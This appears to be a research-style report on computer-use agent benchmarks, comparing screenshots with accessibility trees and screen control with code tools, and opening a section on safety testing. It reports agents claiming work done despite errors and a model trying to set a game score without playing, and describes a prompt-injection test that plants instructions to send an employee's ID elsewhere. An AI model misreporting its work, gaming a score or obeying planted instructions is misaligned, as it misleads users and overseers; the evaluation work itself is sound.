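Speed also matters if someone is waiting for the result. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both times are shorter than the roughly 96 minutes a person needs for the median task. But OpenAI's figures come from simulations and include tasks that the agent didn't finish correctly, so they don't show that Astra would do the same work faster than a person.

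*OSWorld-Human*, by Abhyankar and colleagues, found that agents spend most of their time on calls to the model. It also found that a late step can take three times as long as an early one, because the model has a longer history to process. Removing late steps therefore saves more time than the drop in step count suggests.

The harness adds its own delays. In the OSWorld 2.0 tests, it paused for three seconds after every action to let the screen update. Over 318 actions, these pauses total about 16 minutes.

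### How large a difference has to be

A benchmark contains only a small sample of the tasks that an agent could face, so its score would change somewhat with a different sample. The standard error measures the typical size of this change. For a score p on n tasks that an agent either passes or fails, it is:

```
standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

OSWorld, 86.0% of 361 tasks:       √(0.860 × 0.140 ÷ 361) = 1.8 points
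OSWorld 2.0, 20.6% of 108 tasks:   √(0.206 × 0.794 ÷ 108) = 3.9 points
```

The 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side of a score. Fable 5's true rate on OSWorld could therefore be anywhere from about 82% to 90%, and Opus 4.8's true completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 could be from about 13% to 28%. Comparing two agents on the same tasks is somewhat more precise, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores. Even so, Fable 5's 2.6-point lead over Opus 5 on OSWorld amounts to about nine tasks and could be partly luck.

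An agent's score on the same tasks can also vary between runs, because the agent doesn't act exactly the same way each time. The standard deviation was 1.5 points over ten runs for Agent S3's single-attempt score with GPT-5, and 2.2 points over two runs for Holo3's. Most entries on the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard show a standard deviation of 0.0 only because the maintainers ran those agents once.

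Anthropic's OSWorld 2.0 scores are averages of five runs, which removes much of the variation between runs but none of the variation from the choice of tasks, because all five runs use the same 108 tasks. Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of them and Opus 5 completed 39.6%, a difference of about two tasks. Testing whether Fable 5.1 is better at this kind of work in general would require more tasks, since more runs could only show whether it is better on these 108.

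## Screenshots compared with accessibility trees

In OSWorld's first results, from April 2024, the best agent was GPT-4 reading the accessibility tree without screenshots. It scored more than twice as high as any agent that received only screenshots. The Claude models that now pass more than 80% of the tasks receive screenshots and no tree. Both the models and the harnesses changed between these results, so the scores don't show which kind of observation is better. A controlled comparison keeps the model and tasks the same, still has the agent act through the interface, and changes only whether it receives screenshots, the accessibility tree or both. Even then, the way the agent clicks often changes too, because an agent that reads the tree can usually name the element it wants to click, while one that sees only a screenshot has to choose a position on the screen.

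### What each observation shows and hides

| | Screenshot | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|
| Shows well | Layout, colour, pictures, which window is on top | Names, exact values, states |
| Hides | Anything off screen; small text may be unreadable | Colour, pictures, which element covers another |
| Size | Fixed by the resolution, about 1,200 tokens at 1280×720 for Claude | Grows with the program, up to tens of thousands of tokens |
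| Typical error | Choosing the right control but clicking beside it | Choosing a control that the user couldn't click |

*A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada et al., 2026) describes an OSWorld task in which both errors occur. The agent must first deal with a privacy dialog that covers a flight booking page. With screenshots, the agent recognised the dialog but kept missing its buttons until it ran out of steps. With the accessibility tree, it tried to use the booking form behind the dialog, because the tree listed the two side by side without showing that the dialog blocked the form.

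OSWorld's tree also gives each element's top left corner and size, so the model has to calculate the element's center. The tree may list the same element several times under different tags, and it may include hidden elements. *Tactile* (2026) adds that some trees are out of date or list actions that don't reliably work. Software that reads text from the image has trouble with features such as low contrast, unusual fonts and icons without words.

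### Numbered boxes over a screenshot

Set-of-mark combines the two kinds of observation. The harness draws a numbered box around each control in the screenshot, and the model replies with a command such as "click 14". The harness then looks up the position of box 14 and clicks there. The model can see the layout and colours but doesn't have to work out the coordinates of the click.

The boxes often come from the accessibility tree, in which case a control missing from the tree gets no box. In a spreadsheet, hundreds of cells may each get a box, and XLANG Lab suspected that this clutter cancelled out much of the marks' benefit in OSWorld. An agent also can't use marks to specify an action at an arbitrary point, such as drawing a line across an empty part of a picture.

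The marks help more on some page designs than on others. *TimeWarp* rebuilt three websites in six versions, imitating web design from the early internet to today. With marks, the small model Qwen3-VL-8B completed 2.6% of the tasks on the oldest version and 21.4% on a later one. With the accessibility tree, its scores stayed between 19.4% and 27.5%, probably because the visual design changed more than the underlying structure. With plain screenshots, it completed 0.6% overall.

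*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers computers, phones and the web, suggests also using marks to find out whether an agent failed because it couldn't locate a control or because it couldn't plan the work. It treats set-of-mark as a separate experiment and recommends against mixing set-of-mark scores with those from plain screenshots.

### The OSWorld comparison of 2024

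XLANG Lab tested four observation settings on all 369 tasks, with a limit of 15 steps and the three latest observations and actions in the model's input. These are the success rates for four of the model families:

| Model | Tree | Screenshot | Both | Set-of-mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (GPT-4V for images) | 12.24% | 5.26% | 12.17% | 11.77% |
| GPT-4o | 11.36% | 5.03% | 11.21% | 4.59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.81% | 5.40% | 5.10% | 7.79% |
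| Claude 3 Opus | Not tested | 2.42% | 4.41% | 6.72% |

The two OpenAI models scored more than twice as high with the accessibility tree as with screenshots alone, and adding a screenshot to the tree did not improve their scores. Gemini did about equally well with either. The sampling error is around ±3 points for the higher scores and ±2 for the lower ones, so the OpenAI models' gain is too large to be chance, but many of the smaller differences could be.

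The comparison is mainly of historical interest. Most of these scores are below the 8% that an agent could have earned by declaring every task impossible. The models were so bad at aiming clicks that a text description of the screen was bound to help. XLANG Lab still expected screenshots to work best in the long run, because they need no extra information from the software and resemble what a person sees.

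### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons use better models but rarely test all the settings. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) has 135 office tasks, such as appealing a refused claim, on four simulated hospital, insurance and fax websites. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) uses 330 tasks from WorkArena, a benchmark of workplace software, and limits agents to 15 steps. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) includes a small test on a calendar site, with about 105 runs per setting. Takeshita and colleagues ran an open model on 358 OSWorld tasks, and counted a task as passed if either of two attempts succeeded.

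| Study | Model | Screenshot | Tree | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 51.9% | – |
| Takeshita and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.0% | 15.6% | – |
| *TimeWarp* | Gemma-3 12B | 8.8% | 18.3% | – |
| Enomoto and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 52.4% | 53.6% |
| Enomoto and colleagues | GPT-5.1, high effort | – | 55.8% | 59.7% |
| *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 12.5% | 8.6% |

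The 37-point gap for Claude Opus 4.6 is the largest, but it exaggerates the benefit of reading pages as text. Every control in the simulated websites had the kind of clean, stable label that real hospital software rarely provides. The agent that read the tree also received the whole page without scrolling and could download or upload a file with a single command. The screenshot agent had to do everything with the mouse and keyboard.

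The harness also mattered a great deal. When Bedi and colleagues replaced their own screenshot harness with Anthropic's computer-use tool, Opus 4.6 rose from 14.8% to 36.3%, still working from screenshots. GPT-5.4 rose from 5.9% to 26.7% with OpenAI's tool. Testing only their own harness would have greatly understated how well the models can work from screenshots. The remaining gap of 15.6 points for Opus 4.6 is probably too large to be due to chance, though the better labels and file commands may explain much of it.

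The result for Qwen3-VL-32B may have a similar problem. A screenshot score of 7.0% is very low for a 2025 model, and a harness that misread the scale of the model's coordinates would produce the same pattern. The study's comparison of different versions of the tree is more informative. Takeshita and colleagues wrote rules that separate dialogs from the background, remove duplicates, shorten long text and group the remaining controls by region. The shortened tree used 22% of the tokens and raised the score from 15.6% to 20.7%. Removing redundancy alone left the score at 15.6%, so shortening the tree wasn't enough to improve it. The rules come from 145 screens of the kinds of program that OSWorld uses, and might help less with other kinds.

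Adding a screenshot to the accessibility tree made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1, which gained 1.2 and 3.9 points, or about 4 and 13 tasks. But the agents in this test always clicked by element reference, so the screenshot could only help them understand the page, not aim their clicks. The screenshots also had no marks linking visible buttons to their lines in the tree.

Enomoto and colleagues found that the full HTML helped these models much more. Sonnet 4.6 rose from 52.4% to 67.0%, and GPT-5.1 from 55.8% to 73.3%. The HTML included layout information, such as which element lies on top of another, and overlapping elements intercepted fewer of GPT-5.1's clicks. Most of Sonnet's gain came from list-filtering tasks, where it solved about 39 more of the 60. Weaker models often got worse with HTML. The open model gpt-oss-20b fell from 46.4% to 27.6% at high effort, and referred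 more often to elements that didn't exist. Two text observations can therefore differ from each other more than a tree differs from a tree with a screenshot.

The best evidence for giving agents both a screenshot and an accessibility tree comes from business software. *EntWorld* (2026) found that agents did best with both and worst with screenshots alone. The tree alone was inadequate for older enterprise programs, whose developers had often labelled controls incompletely or inconsistently.

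### Whether text is still ahead

These recent comparisons suggest that strong models depend on text much less than they used to, though none shows a model doing better with screenshots alone than with a tree. In Guan and colleagues' tests of single controls, GPT-5 mini needed a tree to do well, but Gemini 3 Flash did just as well from screenshots alone. Claude Fable 5 also scored high on OSWorld without a tree, which leaves little room for one to help on short desktop tasks.

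It is unclear how far the gap has closed. Opus 4.6 scored 3.5 times as high with the accessibility tree as with screenshots in the same harness, but only 1.4 times as high when it used Anthropic's tool for the screenshots. The ratio for GPT-4o in 2024 was 2.3. The benchmarks differ, and the comparisons don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which may well have closed more of the gap. Small open models still do much better with text.

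Agents make grounding errors even when they receive both a screenshot and an accessibility tree. In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people used an agent in their everyday work for three weeks, giving it 1,258 commands in 12 desktop programs. GPT-5 received a screenshot and a tree at every step and fully completed 52.5% of the commands. Almost a quarter of its failures involved actions that didn't fit the current screen, such as naming a control that wasn't there. When asked to protect a Word document with a password, a model looked for the command under the "Home" tab instead of "Review". Neither a screenshot nor a tree shows the contents of an unopened menu, so the model has to explore or rely on memory.

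### Agents limited to a keyboard or a magnified view

The people in that study used screen readers, which read the interface aloud and work mainly from the keyboard. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-CUA Dataset*, tested how well agents work under similar limits. They first recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing 60 everyday tasks on Windows, such as making a chart in Excel or adding a frying pan to an online shopping cart. Then they gave the tasks to two agents:

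| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 78.3% | 20.0% |
| Keyboard only | 41.7% | 0% |
| Screen magnified to 150% | 28.3% | 0% |

Claude's drops of 37 and 50 points are far larger than the sampling error for 60 tasks. The keyboard condition imitates how a screen-reader user acts but not how they perceive the screen, so it doesn't test working from text. It does show that nearly half of Claude's successes depended on having a mouse, even though many of the same actions have keyboard shortcuts.

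The magnified view made every icon larger but hid much of the screen. At 150%, a full-screen magnifier shows only about 44% of the desktop at a time (1 ÷ 1.5²). An agent that zooms in by choice can return to the full view, but this agent had to move the magnified area around to find anything. The result suggests that agents benefit more from seeing the overall layout than from having larger controls. It is weaker evidence about how well agents could help people who use magnifiers, because the researchers found that the agents didn't reproduce the finer points of how people use such tools.

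### Whether benchmarks use unusually well-labelled controls

Agents that read accessibility trees depend on labels, and many controls have none. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured this in two collections of Android screens that researchers use to train and test agents. In Rico, from 2017, 17.7% of the elements that needed a written description had one, compared with 57.3% in AndroidControl, from 2024. The collections cover different apps, so the difference doesn't show that developers have become better at labelling. Text fields, checkboxes and switches were the worst labelled. Even in AndroidControl, only 27% of them had descriptions.

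AndroidControl also records which controls people touched during tasks. Among tappable icons and other graphics without text, 70% of the touched ones had a description, compared with 61% of the others on the same screens. About 5.5 points of the difference arose because people's tasks involved better-labelled screens, and about 3.5 because people touched better-labelled icons within a screen.

This could inflate benchmark scores, because tasks based on such recordings test agents on controls that are easier to identify from text. Suppose an agent chooses correctly 95% of the time when an icon has a description and 60% when it doesn't (both figures are invented). Its success rate per icon would be:

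```
touched icons:  (70% × 95%) + (30% × 60%) = 84.5%
other icons:    (61% × 95%) + (39% × 60%) = 81.4%
```

The agent would complete a task with five such icons 43% of the time if they were the touched kind and 36% of the time if they were the others. Screenshot agents should be less affected, since they can see an icon even if it has no label.

It is unclear whether this happens in practice, because the data contain human demonstrations and no agent runs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say they can't test whether agents in real use need controls more like the ones people touched in the demonstrations or more like the others. If agents mostly do what people ask for, they may need the same well-labelled controls that people use, and the inflation would be small. The 9-point difference also applies only to icons, and it was 3.3 points among all clickable elements that needed a description. The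 researchers suggest reporting success separately for controls with and without descriptions, which would show directly whether the inflation occurs.

### Choosing an observation

The main argument for testing with screenshots alone is that every platform can supply them. Shen and colleagues chose them for their main experiments on Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web because accessibility trees vary between systems and programs, and some programs supply none. With trees, a low score on one platform might only mean that its programs were poorly labelled. An agent can also use screenshots when it views a machine remotely and cannot access the machine's software.

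Some platforms can be harder for an agent than others even when it works from screenshots on all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85.4% of the Linux tasks but 41.7% of the iOS tasks, while people scored about 75% on both. Missing accessibility labels can't explain the gap, because the agent worked from screenshots. It may have had less practice with phone controls, or the different tools it used to act on each platform may have contributed.

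Accessibility trees give exact values and element references that keep working when a button moves. They are also easier to reproduce than screenshots because they don't depend on fonts or window sizes. Models that can't process images can use them too, which is one reason *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* uses only trees in its main experiments.

Text also often takes fewer tokens than a screenshot, but not always. In the WorkArena tests, GPT-5.1's input averaged 6,720 tokens per step with the tree and 56,653 with HTML, while adding a screenshot to the tree added only about 730. A short page or a filtered list of controls can take fewer tokens than an image, but a large spreadsheet can take many times more. Text has a clearer advantage when the agent needs to remember earlier pages, because the harness can send only the changes. With the last nine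 pages in its history, GPT-5.1 scored 58.8% whether it received them in full, at 39,011 tokens per step, or only the differences, at 13,670.

Evaluators should give an agent only screenshots if they want to know whether it can use ordinary software as a person does. Supplying a good accessibility tree will tell them more about how well the agent plans and follows instructions, since fewer runs will fail because of a missed click.

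## Screen control compared with code tools on the same tasks

The agents in the last section observed the screen in different ways, but they all had to act through it. An agent with code tools can often change the underlying file, setting or database directly. On many tasks, this works about as well as using the mouse and keyboard and costs much less, but passing a task this way is evidence of a different ability from screen control.

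### One cell, filled in two ways

A small task from Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), a study by a firm that benchmarks AI models, makes the difference clear. The agent has to fill in the June total in cell C5 of this spreadsheet and save the file:

```
     A       B      C
1    Item    May    June
2    Paper   120    130
3    Ink     48     52
4    Tape    16     18
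5    Total   184
```

An agent that works from the screen reads 130, 52 and 18 in a screenshot and adds them up. It clicks C5 at (210, 237), types 200, presses Enter and checks that the program has saved the file. An agent with code tools can instead run a short script that uses openpyxl, a Python library for spreadsheets:

```
from openpyxl import load_workbook
book = load_workbook("Supplies.xlsx")
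sheet = book.active
sheet["C5"] = sum(sheet[f"C{row}"].value for row in range(2, 5))
book.save("Supplies.xlsx")
```

The agent using the screen might misread 52 as 62, click B5 and overwrite the May total, or finish before the file has saved. The script reads the exact numbers and can't miss the cell, but it can go wrong in other ways. If the agent writes `range(2, 4)`, the total leaves out the tape. If the workbook has several sheets, `book.active` may be the wrong one. openpyxl also drops some things it can't read, such as drawn shapes, when it saves a file. And if the file is open in a window, the spreadsheet program may later save its old version over the new one.

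Either agent could enter the formula `=SUM(C2:C4)` instead of a number, which would be more useful to most people because the total would update. But openpyxl saves a formula without its result, so a scorer that reads only stored results would read the cell as empty and fail an agent that wrote the formula with openpyxl.

In Artificial Analysis' example, the scorer checks that C5 shows 200 and that the other cells haven't changed, so both runs pass. Passing with screen control is evidence that the agent can read a screen and click on a cell. Passing with code is evidence that it knows a file format and a library, which doesn't require vision.

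### Coding agents on OSWorld

In May 2026, Bowen Wang tested how far agents could get on OSWorld-Verified with code. For *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026), he placed two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, inside each task's virtual machine. He gave them the task as written and no special software for controlling the screen. These are the success rates:

| Model | Coding agent | Coding agent, after an audit | Same model controlling the screen |
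|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% (Codex) | 71.8% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.9% (Claude Code) | 68.5% | 78.0% |

The audit raised each model's score by about 18 points, or more than 60 extra passes. A correction of this size is plausible because OSWorld's developers wrote its scoring scripts for agents that use the programs in the ordinary way. In a similar test, Li and colleagues found that the scripts failed to count some tasks that an agent had completed through files or the browser's debugging interface. The scripts also gave credit for supposed edits in the image editor GIMP that had changed no pixels.

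After the audit, the coding agents were still 7 and 10 points behind. These gaps are an imprecise measure of how much the screen helps, since Wang lists no audited scores for screen control. In the check by Dong and colleagues described earlier, 8 of 57 recorded failures on OSWorld were actually successes. At that rate, GPT-5.5's screen score would rise by about 3 points and the gap would widen to about 10. The harnesses also differed, and Wang's coding agents may have seen the screen, since a coding agent can take screenshots from the command line. Still, the result shows that agents can do most OSWorld tasks without a ready-made tool for the mouse and screen, a share well above the 45% that Epoch AI estimated from reading the tasks.

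Li and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison with GPT-5.5. They kept the environment, task wording and scorer the same, and changed only the tools and their description in the prompt. The command-line agent received no images, but it could control the browser through an automation interface. The scorer was a second copy of GPT-5.5 that had the benchmark's success criteria and could inspect the machine. People reviewed its verdicts.

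| OSWorld tasks | Passed by command line | Passed by screen | Steps by command line | Steps by screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.1% | 77.3% | 14.3 | 29.0 |
| Spreadsheets | 91.5% | 89.4% | 9.8 | 30.3 |
| Text documents | 78.3% | 87.0% | 11.3 | 27.6 |
| Image editing | 57.7% | 42.3% | 17.9 | 24.7 |
| Several programs | 79.2% | 83.7% | 16.4 | 42.3 |

Screen control and the command line were about equally successful overall, but the command line took half as many steps. The differences between programs are mostly too small to interpret. The 15-point lead in image editing, for example, is a difference of four tasks out of 26. The scoring may also have slightly disadvantaged the screen agent on impossible tasks, because it could miss a refusal that appeared only on the screen.

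Without a screen-control tool, GPT-5.5 scored 71.8% in one study and 79.1% in the other. This 7.3-point difference comes from the harness and the scoring, and it is as large as the gap that remained after Wang's audit. That gap is therefore weak evidence that seeing the screen helps on these tasks.

Average step counts can also mislead, because the two methods may succeed on different tasks. *CUA-Universe* (2026) compares screen control with and without a command line on 244 OSWorld tasks. It avoids this problem by comparing steps and tokens only on tasks that the agent solved both ways.

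### Free coding and ready-made commands

"Code tools" range from a short list of commands to a full programming environment, and results depend heavily on which the agent gets. Wei and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 343 OpenComputer tasks that suit both code tools and screen control. With a command line, Python and ready-made commands for controlling programs, it passed 67.2% of the tasks and took an average of 141 seconds per task. With screen control, it passed 73.0% but took an average of 622 seconds. The 6-point difference in pass rate could partly be chance, but the difference in speed is far too large for that.

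Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a much stricter comparison in *GUI vs. CLI*. They adapted OpenComputer tasks into 440 tasks in 18 programs, with instructions that describe the result but name no menus or commands. The screen agents and command-line agents had the same starting files and scoring scripts. The screen agents could use only screenshots, the mouse and the keyboard. The command-line agents could change things only through ready-made commands for each program, and could not edit files directly or write their own code for the task.

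Under these rules, agents did much better with screen control than with commands. GPT-5.4 passed 59.1% of the tasks with screen control and 24.3% with commands, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 55.9% and 24.3%. The best command-line agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%.

Most of the shortfall came from the commands. The original set could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the scorers' checks, by the researchers' count. For example, one task was to add four chapter labels to a recording in the audio editor Audacity. Every screen agent did this through the program's menus, but every command-line agent failed because the commands didn't reliably create labels that the scorer could find. The opposite happened with a four-page diagram. The commands could create pages, shapes and connectors directly, but the screen agents ran out of steps after drawing only part of the diagram.

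Zhou and colleagues then had a coding agent add and repair commands until the commands covered every check. GPT-5.5's success rate rose to 69.3%, higher than any screen agent's. The repairs used information from the scorers, so this isn't a fair result for a real command-line agent, and the researchers treat it as an upper limit. But it suggests that a poor set of code tools can lead to a low score.

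The choice of tools matters a lot for spreadsheet tasks. With free coding, GPT-5.5 passed 91.5% of OSWorld's spreadsheet tasks. With ready-made commands, it passed 47.2% of the spreadsheet tasks in the stricter test, and 41.7% after the repairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.4 working from the screen. The tasks differ, but an agent that can write its own short scripts has little need for ready-made commands.

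In a sample of 80 failures by screen agents, about 61% came from carrying out a procedure wrongly, such as skipping a confirmation or stopping too early, and the rest came from not finding the right control. Telling GPT-5.4 exactly which menus to use barely raised its success rate on 176 tasks, from 59.7% to 60.2%, but reduced its average time from 397 to 315 seconds.

The choice of tasks can also decide the result in advance. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) compared screen control with the command line on 45 phone tasks that the researchers chose because they favour the command line, such as filtering many items by several conditions. Every command-line agent beat every screen agent, and the best passed 68.9% of the tasks. The choice of models also favoured the command line, because its agents included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.3 Codex, while the screen agents were open models with 8 to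 32 billion parameters.

### Office work in a browser

In December 2026, Artificial Analysis compared how the newest models performed with screen control and with code tools. Each of its 52 tasks gives the agent a short brief and some files to edit in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. A program then checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit.

The screen agents had 15 browser tools, such as clicking, typing and switching tabs, plus one for batching actions and one for finishing the task. They received no accessibility tree and no text from inside the documents. Web versions of Office draw much of their interface on a canvas, so an agent that read the page's text would have had trouble with the spreadsheet grid anyway. Most tasks allowed 120 turns and two hours.

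GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 had partial scores of 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol had 97%. Most of the lost points came from two tasks in which the agent has to follow a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, all four models scored at least 99.5%.

Artificial Analysis then ran the same tasks without a browser. The agents had the same briefs and files, and could run code, view an image or finish. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher at a half to a third of the cost. Terra cost $0.087 per attempt with code and $0.17 in the browser, while Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. On 25 longer banking tasks, with a median of ten source files, using code cut costs by about 80% for Terra and about 90% for GPT-6 Luna.

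Code tools probably did better because they read exact values. Artificial Analysis found that misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of the points each of seven models lost in the browser. Five models, including Terra, Sol and Opus 5.5, lost no points through clicking, typing or saving.

The agents rarely reported their mistakes. In 400 attempts, an agent finished the task but lost points, and in 349 of these it reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. An agent that reads a 3 as an 8 has no reason to think anything is wrong, so this isn't necessarily dishonest, but users can't rely on the agent's report to find the errors. Trying again doesn't always help either. For the four models that Artificial Analysis checked, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong in every attempt.

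Artificial Analysis calls this kind of work solved, which is reasonable for short, clearly described edits in three common programs. It tried several ways to make the tasks harder, but none produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use. Results from OSWorld 2.0 suggest that long tasks are still much harder.

### Which route agents choose

Agents in *OSWORLD 2.0* saw the desktop through screenshots, but they could also open a terminal or write scripts. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces or files. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% of its effort on these and about 37% on the graphical interface.

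The harness may explain part of this difference. The Claude models acted through Anthropic's desktop tool, while GPT-5.5 had to write even its mouse clicks as Python code, so switching to a script that skipped the mouse was a small change. GPT-5.5 did well on tasks where it could reach the data directly, but did worse when the rules it had to follow appeared only in the windows it skipped.

The developers suggest that switching back and forth between screen control and code tools itself causes failure. MiniMax M3 did this most and scored zero on 45% of the tasks, compared with 31% for Opus 4.7 and 19% for GPT-5.5. But they ran each model only once and warn that strategy and ability are hard to separate. A weak agent may well switch because it is already failing.

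An agent's choice between screen control and code also depends on the task. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports that Qwen-UI-Agent, which was designed to combine the two, used the command line for 40.7% of its actions on OSWorld-Verified and 55.1% on OSWorld 2.0. The longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0 probably involve more of the file handling and repetition that scripts are good at.

Counting an agent's calls to each tool can mislead about whether it worked through the screen or through code. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 both a command line and a set of desktop tools, 33.9% of its calls went to the desktop tools. But the model often operated the desktop through the command line. It took screenshots from the command line 2.2 times as often as with the screenshot tool, and it also used the command line 521 times to move the mouse, type or manage windows. When the researchers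 counted these calls as screen control too, the share rose to 62.9%.

### Tasks that need both routes

Most benchmarks that offer both routes don't require them. OSWorld-MCP, for instance, adds ready-made tools to OSWorld through the Model Context Protocol, and MCPWorld does something similar for a set of applications. Li and colleagues compared published results from both with their own benchmark, WeaveBench, whose 114 tasks each require the agent to combine the screen with code:

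| Benchmark | Screen only | Code or MCP tools only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-MCP | 40.1% | Not given | 43.3% |
| MCPWorld | 70.7% | 53.2% | 75.1% |
| WeaveBench (Claude Opus 4.7) | 1.8% | 3.5% | 35.1% |

In one WeaveBench task, the agent has to repair the design of a small communications circuit, then open a recording of its signals in a viewer and mark the corrected part. The task requires pictures from the viewer, but one agent also ran a script to find the exact times in the recording. When it zoomed to the wrong place in the viewer, it used those times to find the right one.

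Agents limited to either screen control or code tools score very low on WeaveBench partly because of its rules. Many tasks require screenshots of a particular program, which an agent without screen access can't honestly provide. Screen-only agents failed because their screenshots filled the context window before the task ended, and they might have done better with a harness that removed old images. WeaveBench is therefore better evidence of how well agents combine the two methods than of how much each one contributes.

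Combining screen control with code tools introduces new errors. In one run, GPT-5.4 correctly edited a document from the command line and then opened it in LibreOffice, which still displayed the old version. The agent concluded that its change had failed, repeated it, and overwrote the correct file with an outdated one.

The results also depended on the harness. Opus 4.7 passed 41.2% of the tasks in Claude Code but 13.2% in Codex, while GPT-5.5 passed 35.1% in Codex and 14.9% in Claude Code. Each model did much better in its own company's harness, perhaps because it had been trained with those tools.

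### Whether bypassing the interface should count

Evaluators disagree about how to treat an agent that gets the right result without using the interface. One view is that only the result matters. A person who asks for a hotel room wants a reservation and probably doesn't care whether the agent clicked a button. Wei and colleagues apply this principle in their scoring scripts, which check the program's final state and accept any route to it. Wang also argues for "universal digital agents" that move freely between the command line, graphical interfaces, files and websites.

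The other view is that bypassing the screen hides a weakness. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that "interface-using agents mostly avoid the interface". Steelman Labs is a start-up that is developing a screen-control model, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its examples from OSWorld 2.0 are specific:

- To book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the website's source code, found the address to which the site sends its bookings, and sent the reservation there directly.
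- To buy a train ticket, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Opus model both sent the order straight to the site's programming interface.
- To combine two pictures in GIMP, GPT-5.5 wrote a Python script.
- In a task that involved playing a game, Opus 4.7 tried to set the score to 150 without playing for it.

The first three agents took an unusual route to something the user wanted, while in the last example, a score of 150 is worthless if nobody played the game. Even someone who cares only about results should fail that run, but a scorer that reads only the stored score would pass it.

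Steelman Labs gives three reasons why it matters whether an agent uses software through its interface or bypasses it. Some software can only be used through its interface. Bypassing an interface can also have side effects that its developers didn't plan for. For example, a booking form might warn the customer about a cancellation fee, and an agent that sends the reservation directly would never see the warning. Finally, Steelman Labs argues that clicking a button should be cheaper and more reliable than working out how a website communicates with its server.

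The third reason is the weakest, at least for office files, where Artificial Analysis found code to be cheaper and slightly more accurate. It may still hold for websites, where the agent first has to discover how the site works. Steelman Labs also claims that agents avoid the interface because they can't use it as well as people do. The office results contradict this for ordinary buttons and cells, though office programs mostly wait for the user and so rarely require quick reactions. Steelman Labs has better evidence from WebGames, a set of simple tasks that test reaction time and mouse control. It reports that people succeed at these tasks more than 95% of the time and that models do far worse.

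The first reason is much stronger. If an agent passes a benchmark mostly through scripts, its score is poor evidence of how it would do in a program on a remote desktop, where it can only look, click and type. Zhou and colleagues restricted their agents for a related reason. They argue that when an agent can mix screenshots, scripts and direct edits, it is hard to tell which one led to its success.

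Much of the disagreement is therefore about what people use a score to predict. A company that will give its agent a command line should test it with one. A company whose main program has no programming interface needs a test without code tools, or one in which they don't help. Benchmarks differ in how much they emphasize the graphical interface. *OSWORLD 2.0* focuses on its use but lets agents write code. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, treats the interface as one tool among several and names graphical software as the main tool in only 34% of its public tasks.

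Forbidding code altogether no longer separates the two routes cleanly, because GPT-6 Astra can control the screen through short scripts, as OpenAI recommends. The model looks at a screenshot, runs a short group of actions and looks again. To fill in the June total, it could send this:

```
pyautogui.click(210, 237)
pyautogui.write("200")
pyautogui.press("enter")
```

This is a Python script, but it depends on reading the screen and aiming correctly, just like a click through the older computer tool. The openpyxl script from the beginning of the section could run through the same tool without touching the interface. An evaluator who wants to test screen control with GPT-6 Astra therefore has to restrict the scripts, for example to screenshots, mouse movements and key presses. Otherwise, the evaluator has to read the scripts to find out which ability the agent used.

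## Measuring harm with these tools

An agent that can send email, move money and delete files for its user can also do these things when it shouldn't. Evaluators test for this with the same browsers and desktops they use to test ability. Most of the tests ask one of three questions:

| Question | What the evaluator adds | What counts as a failure | Measure of ordinary success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent obey instructions planted in what it reads? | A prompt injection in a page, file or message | The agent does what the planted text asks | The user's own task, with and without the planted text |
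| Does it carry out harmful requests? | A user who asks for something harmful | The agent goes ahead instead of refusing | Similar but harmless requests |
| Does it cause damage during legitimate work? | Something that can go wrong, such as a password in a folder the agent has to publish | The damage has happened by the end of the run | The usual score on the same task |

An agent that did nothing would pass all three tests, so a low failure rate means little without the measure in the last column.

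### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

Suppose an agent has to file a holiday request on a company's staff website, and a notice planted on the page contains instructions to send the employee's ID number to an outside address. The scorer checks whether the agent filed the request and whether it sent the number. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the agent follows the planted instructions.

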